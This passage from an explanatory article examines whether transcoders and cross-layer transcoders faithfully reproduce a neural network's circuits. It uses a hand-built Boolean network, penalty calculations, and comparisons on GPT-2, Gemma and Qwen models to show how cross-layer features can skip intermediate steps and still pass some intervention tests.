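In the toy model, this removed the datapoint feature, although the ordinary features for the three numbers stayed slightly rotated. Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting and lists two complications. A transcoder might match the Jacobian spuriously by learning features with large weights that barely activate, which change its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. And a model that spreads its concepts over shared neurons has a blurred Jacobian, so one would not want to copy it exactly.

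*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports the same comparison on a real model, Gemma-3 4B, where the Jacobians of one layer and its transcoder have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Features that closely copy a single neuron account for all of that agreement, and the remaining features alone reach about 0.05. Some mismatch is expected from Olah's second complication, so 0.3 doesn't mean that 70% of the mechanism is wrong. The paper also compares pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In transcoders with 256,000 features, only about 20,000 features had a close match in the other run, and most of those were copies of neurons. If a feature disappears when the transcoder is retrained, it is hard to treat it as a step in the model's computation.

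*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a testbed where researchers know the true features. Transcoders recovered the directions that the network writes with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders. Imitating a computation seems to be a more reliable way to find its parts than reconstructing a vector, although a perfect match would score 1.

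### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Olah's transcoder replaces a single layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom, because its features can also supply the output of later layers. Georg Lange and three co-authors examine the consequences in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). The work began as a one-week project that they published on a research forum, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists a paper with that title. They thank Michael Hanna, who worked on circuit-tracer, and Joshua Batson, who worked on Anthropic's methods paper, for feedback.

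They built a two-layer network by hand, so they knew its mechanism. It takes four inputs that are each 1 or −1 and works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which combines their results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

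If $a$ and $b$ differ, exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1. Likewise, if $c$ and $d$ differ, exactly one of $g$ and $h$ is 1. The sum reaches 2 only if both pairs differ, and then $i$ is 1. Otherwise $i$ is 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders, with 32 features per layer, on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and activated only when the answer was yes, as the real neuron does. The CLT used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each recognised one of the four inputs with the answer yes, and wrote both the first layer's results and the final answer. The other four detected a pair that did not differ and cancelled the corresponding results.

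A single feature can compute what takes the real network two layers because there are so few possible inputs. For example, with invented weights, $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 when $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. A feature like that can write $e = 1$ and $g = 1$ into the first layer's output and $i = 1$ into the second's. The CLT passes Olah's memory test because it has the right values after every layer, but it calculates the answer directly from the inputs and never uses $e$ to $h$. The real network's second layer does depend on them, and the network failed when the researchers broke the connection between the two layers.

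### Why the penalty favours the shorter route

Lange and colleagues blame the way training charges for active features. The CLT penalty in Anthropic's methods paper is

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the vectors that the feature writes, at every layer, into one long vector. The length of a joined vector grows slowly. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, whereas $N$ separate features would have a total length of $N$. The tanh function then flattens the cost further, because it never exceeds 1. The table compares the two options for an activation of 1 and an invented setting of $c = 2$, leaving out $\lambda$.

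| Layers written to | One feature, total length | Separate features, total length | One feature, penalty | Separate features, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.99 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 5 | 1.00 | 4.82 |

Once a feature is active, writing to a second layer adds 0.03 to the penalty, while a new feature in that layer adds 0.96. The CLT was designed to use this difference when several layers amplify the same concept. But the training objective does not distinguish a repeated concept from a new one that the model computes from the first.

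The Boolean example shows that a CLT can skip a real step, but it is less clear evidence that the penalty is the reason. Over the 16 inputs, the real network averages 1.25 active neurons, while the CLT that the researchers analysed in detail uses about 2 active features, so the true circuit is sparser than the false one by a simple count. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers standardised the activations before training, and a transcoder may then have to produce a nonzero output even where the neuron is off.

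The false circuit also depends on the problem being small. With 20 pairs instead of two, the same design would need 41 neurons, but a one-step lookup table would need a feature for each of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) inputs with the answer yes. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may not be feasible in real language models. They are likely only in narrower cases where a few common inputs lead to an answer through a middle step, such as a question about a well-known city and its state capital.

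### Different graphs for the same behaviour

A real language model has no known circuit to compare with, so the researchers looked for signs that CLTs rely too much on early layers. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, using 100 million tokens and 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features per token as its later layers. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly under otherwise matched conditions, had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

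They also compared CLT and per-layer transcoder graphs of Gemma-2 2B on 60 prompts, according to the text, or 45, according to a figure caption. A third of the prompts were memorised passages, a third were written by hand and the rest came from the internet. With the CLT, nearly all the positive direct influence on the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, it built up steadily with depth. The comparison is limited because the transcoders came from different teams, and because a CLT that correctly merged repeated concepts would also shift influence towards early layers.

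CLTs trained on a larger model support the claim only in part. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. With the same type of activation function as Anthropic's, the number of active features per token ranged from about 1 to 28 across layers and was highest in layer 16, not in the first layer. In their own design, the third layer had 13.8 active features per token, more than its low reconstruction error would justify, and the last layer had 0.9. They consider the surplus in the early layers consistent with the account by Lange and colleagues, and find that earlier features supply part of the last layers' output. But most of the activity was in the middle layers, which are the hardest to imitate, so the extreme pattern in GPT-2 does not seem to be a general property of CLTs.

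*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds a preliminary result on two public CLTs, for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. The more of its output a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in the layer it reads from, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer. The paper suggests that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful, but a feature that merges the work of several layers would also look less like a single neuron.

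The main case study by Lange and colleagues concerns the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The two kinds of graph explain this differently:

- In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Together they produce "sell" with a probability of almost 100%. The model applies general grammar, with a little memorisation added.
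- In the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mostly to features in the first two layers that identify particular words or are active almost everywhere. The model looks up a memorised passage.

The researchers tested whether the verb features were just an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The features activated in the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Setting them to −0.7 times their normal strength changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph.

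This is decent evidence that the model has a general representation of verb form that the CLT graph lacks. It is weaker evidence about the licence itself, because features can influence a prediction when steered yet contribute little at normal strength. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right and that the per-layer graph could contain a middle step that Gemma doesn't use. The evidence also comes from only one passage in one model.

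Anthropic's researchers had noticed a similar disagreement. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer graph has a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduces to features in layer 1. The Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph also activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other from layer to layer. None of this appears in the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the underlying model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

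### Whether unfamiliar inputs are a sufficient test

One reader of the forum post asked Lange and colleagues to show inputs on which the CLT and the toy network give different answers, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. This reader judged faithfulness by whether the stand-in still matches the network on unfamiliar inputs.

Such inputs are easy to find for a stand-in with one-step features like the invented one above. One example is $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$. In the original network, $e$ is 2, which is enough to make $i = 1$ even though $c$ and $d$ are equal. The one-step feature gives $2 + 1 + 0 - 3 = 0$, so the stand-in's answer is no.

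Lange replied that the experiment was worth doing, perhaps in real language models too, but that passing it would not prove faithfulness. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would agree even on unfamiliar inputs, but their circuits would differ. The reader answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

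Both positions are reasonable, because people use graphs for different purposes. Agreement on unfamiliar inputs is the right thing to measure for predicting what a model will do in a new situation. But the claims about Claude are about steps, such as whether it uses Texas as an intermediate step or chooses a rhyme before writing the line. Disagreement would show that the stand-in is wrong about those steps, but agreement would not settle whether Claude takes them.

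Another reader thought that a one-layer CLT might be acceptable for a task that one layer can solve, and that the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange answered that a CLT is supposed to reveal how the original network solved the task, which here took two steps, and that the penalty encourages such omissions in general. More case studies are needed to support the claim about the penalty, and the researchers said they were preparing them.

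Their most promising remedy is to penalize each feature by the sum of the lengths of its output vectors, one for each layer, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers is about $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. They had not tested it. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen-3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another of their proposals is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. That would reduce the compute needed for training, but would not stop a feature from skipping a step within that range.

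### Wrong circuits that pass an intervention

The usual defence of attribution graphs is that researchers check them on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this argument about the experiment that swaps Texas for California. The swap uses the transcoder's features, but Claude itself produces the answer "Sacramento". A stand-in that misrepresented Claude's computation would tend to predict effects that do not appear in Claude.

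The strength of this defence depends on the intervention. We can check this in the Boolean network because we know both the real circuit and the false one. The table starts from the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$, for which the answer $i$ is 1.

| Change | Original network | Prediction of the one-step graph |
|---|---|---|
| Set $b$ to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove everything the one-step feature writes, and hold both layers there | 0 | 0 |
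| Set $e$ to 0 after the first layer, and let the second layer run | 0 | 1 |

The false graph passes the first test because the inputs do cause the answer, and it passes the second because that test deletes the answer directly. Only the third test shows that the graph is false. But this one-step graph has no arrow from $e$ to the answer, so a researcher who used it to choose experiments would have no reason to run the third test.

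Skipped steps are therefore the errors that tests are most likely to miss. Anthropic's steering procedure makes them harder to detect because it holds the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, so the model cannot recalculate a skipped step that lies within that range.

A datapoint feature can pass in the same way. Subtracting it on $p$ removes all three outputs, as its graph predicts. Changing only the first of the three numbers would reveal the mismatch, because the transcoder predicts that all three outputs will change, but only one does.

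A middle step invented by a transcoder is easier to detect, because suppressing a step that the model doesn't use should have no effect. But a CLT feature for an invented step can still pass this test if it also writes towards the answer. Suppose a California feature writes "California" to one layer and "Sacramento" to a later one. Injecting it would produce "Sacramento" even in a model that never derives a capital from a state. Zahedi and colleagues avoid this problem in Gemma-3 4B by changing one word's activity at one layer, without a transcoder, and letting the rest of the model run.

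When the stand-in and the original model are disturbed in the same way, the cosine similarity between their responses starts at about 0.8 and falls over several layers. Adding features to the stand-in reduces its reconstruction error but doesn't make its responses more like the original's. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) matched the direction of the effects slightly less well and their size considerably less well. These tests catch errors, but they average over many paths, so they don't identify which arrow in a particular graph is false.

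This matters for the graph of how Claude answers the Dallas question, which has a direct path from Dallas to Austin beside the path through Texas. The direct path could reflect a fact that Claude has memorised, or it could come from the CLT. Suppose Claude worked out Austin only by way of Texas. A feature for Dallas would already be active in an early layer, and letting it also write towards Austin in a later layer would add very little to the penalty. The graph would then show a shortcut that Claude doesn't have.

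The same argument makes the Texas step more credible, because the CLT kept it despite a penalty that favours leaving it out. To test whether Claude itself uses the shortcut, researchers could remove Texas from the original model at normal strength, as in the toy model of the Dallas question, and let the later layers run. The removal would have to be complete, because any part of "Texas" that the CLT's features missed would still lead to Austin and look just like a shortcut.
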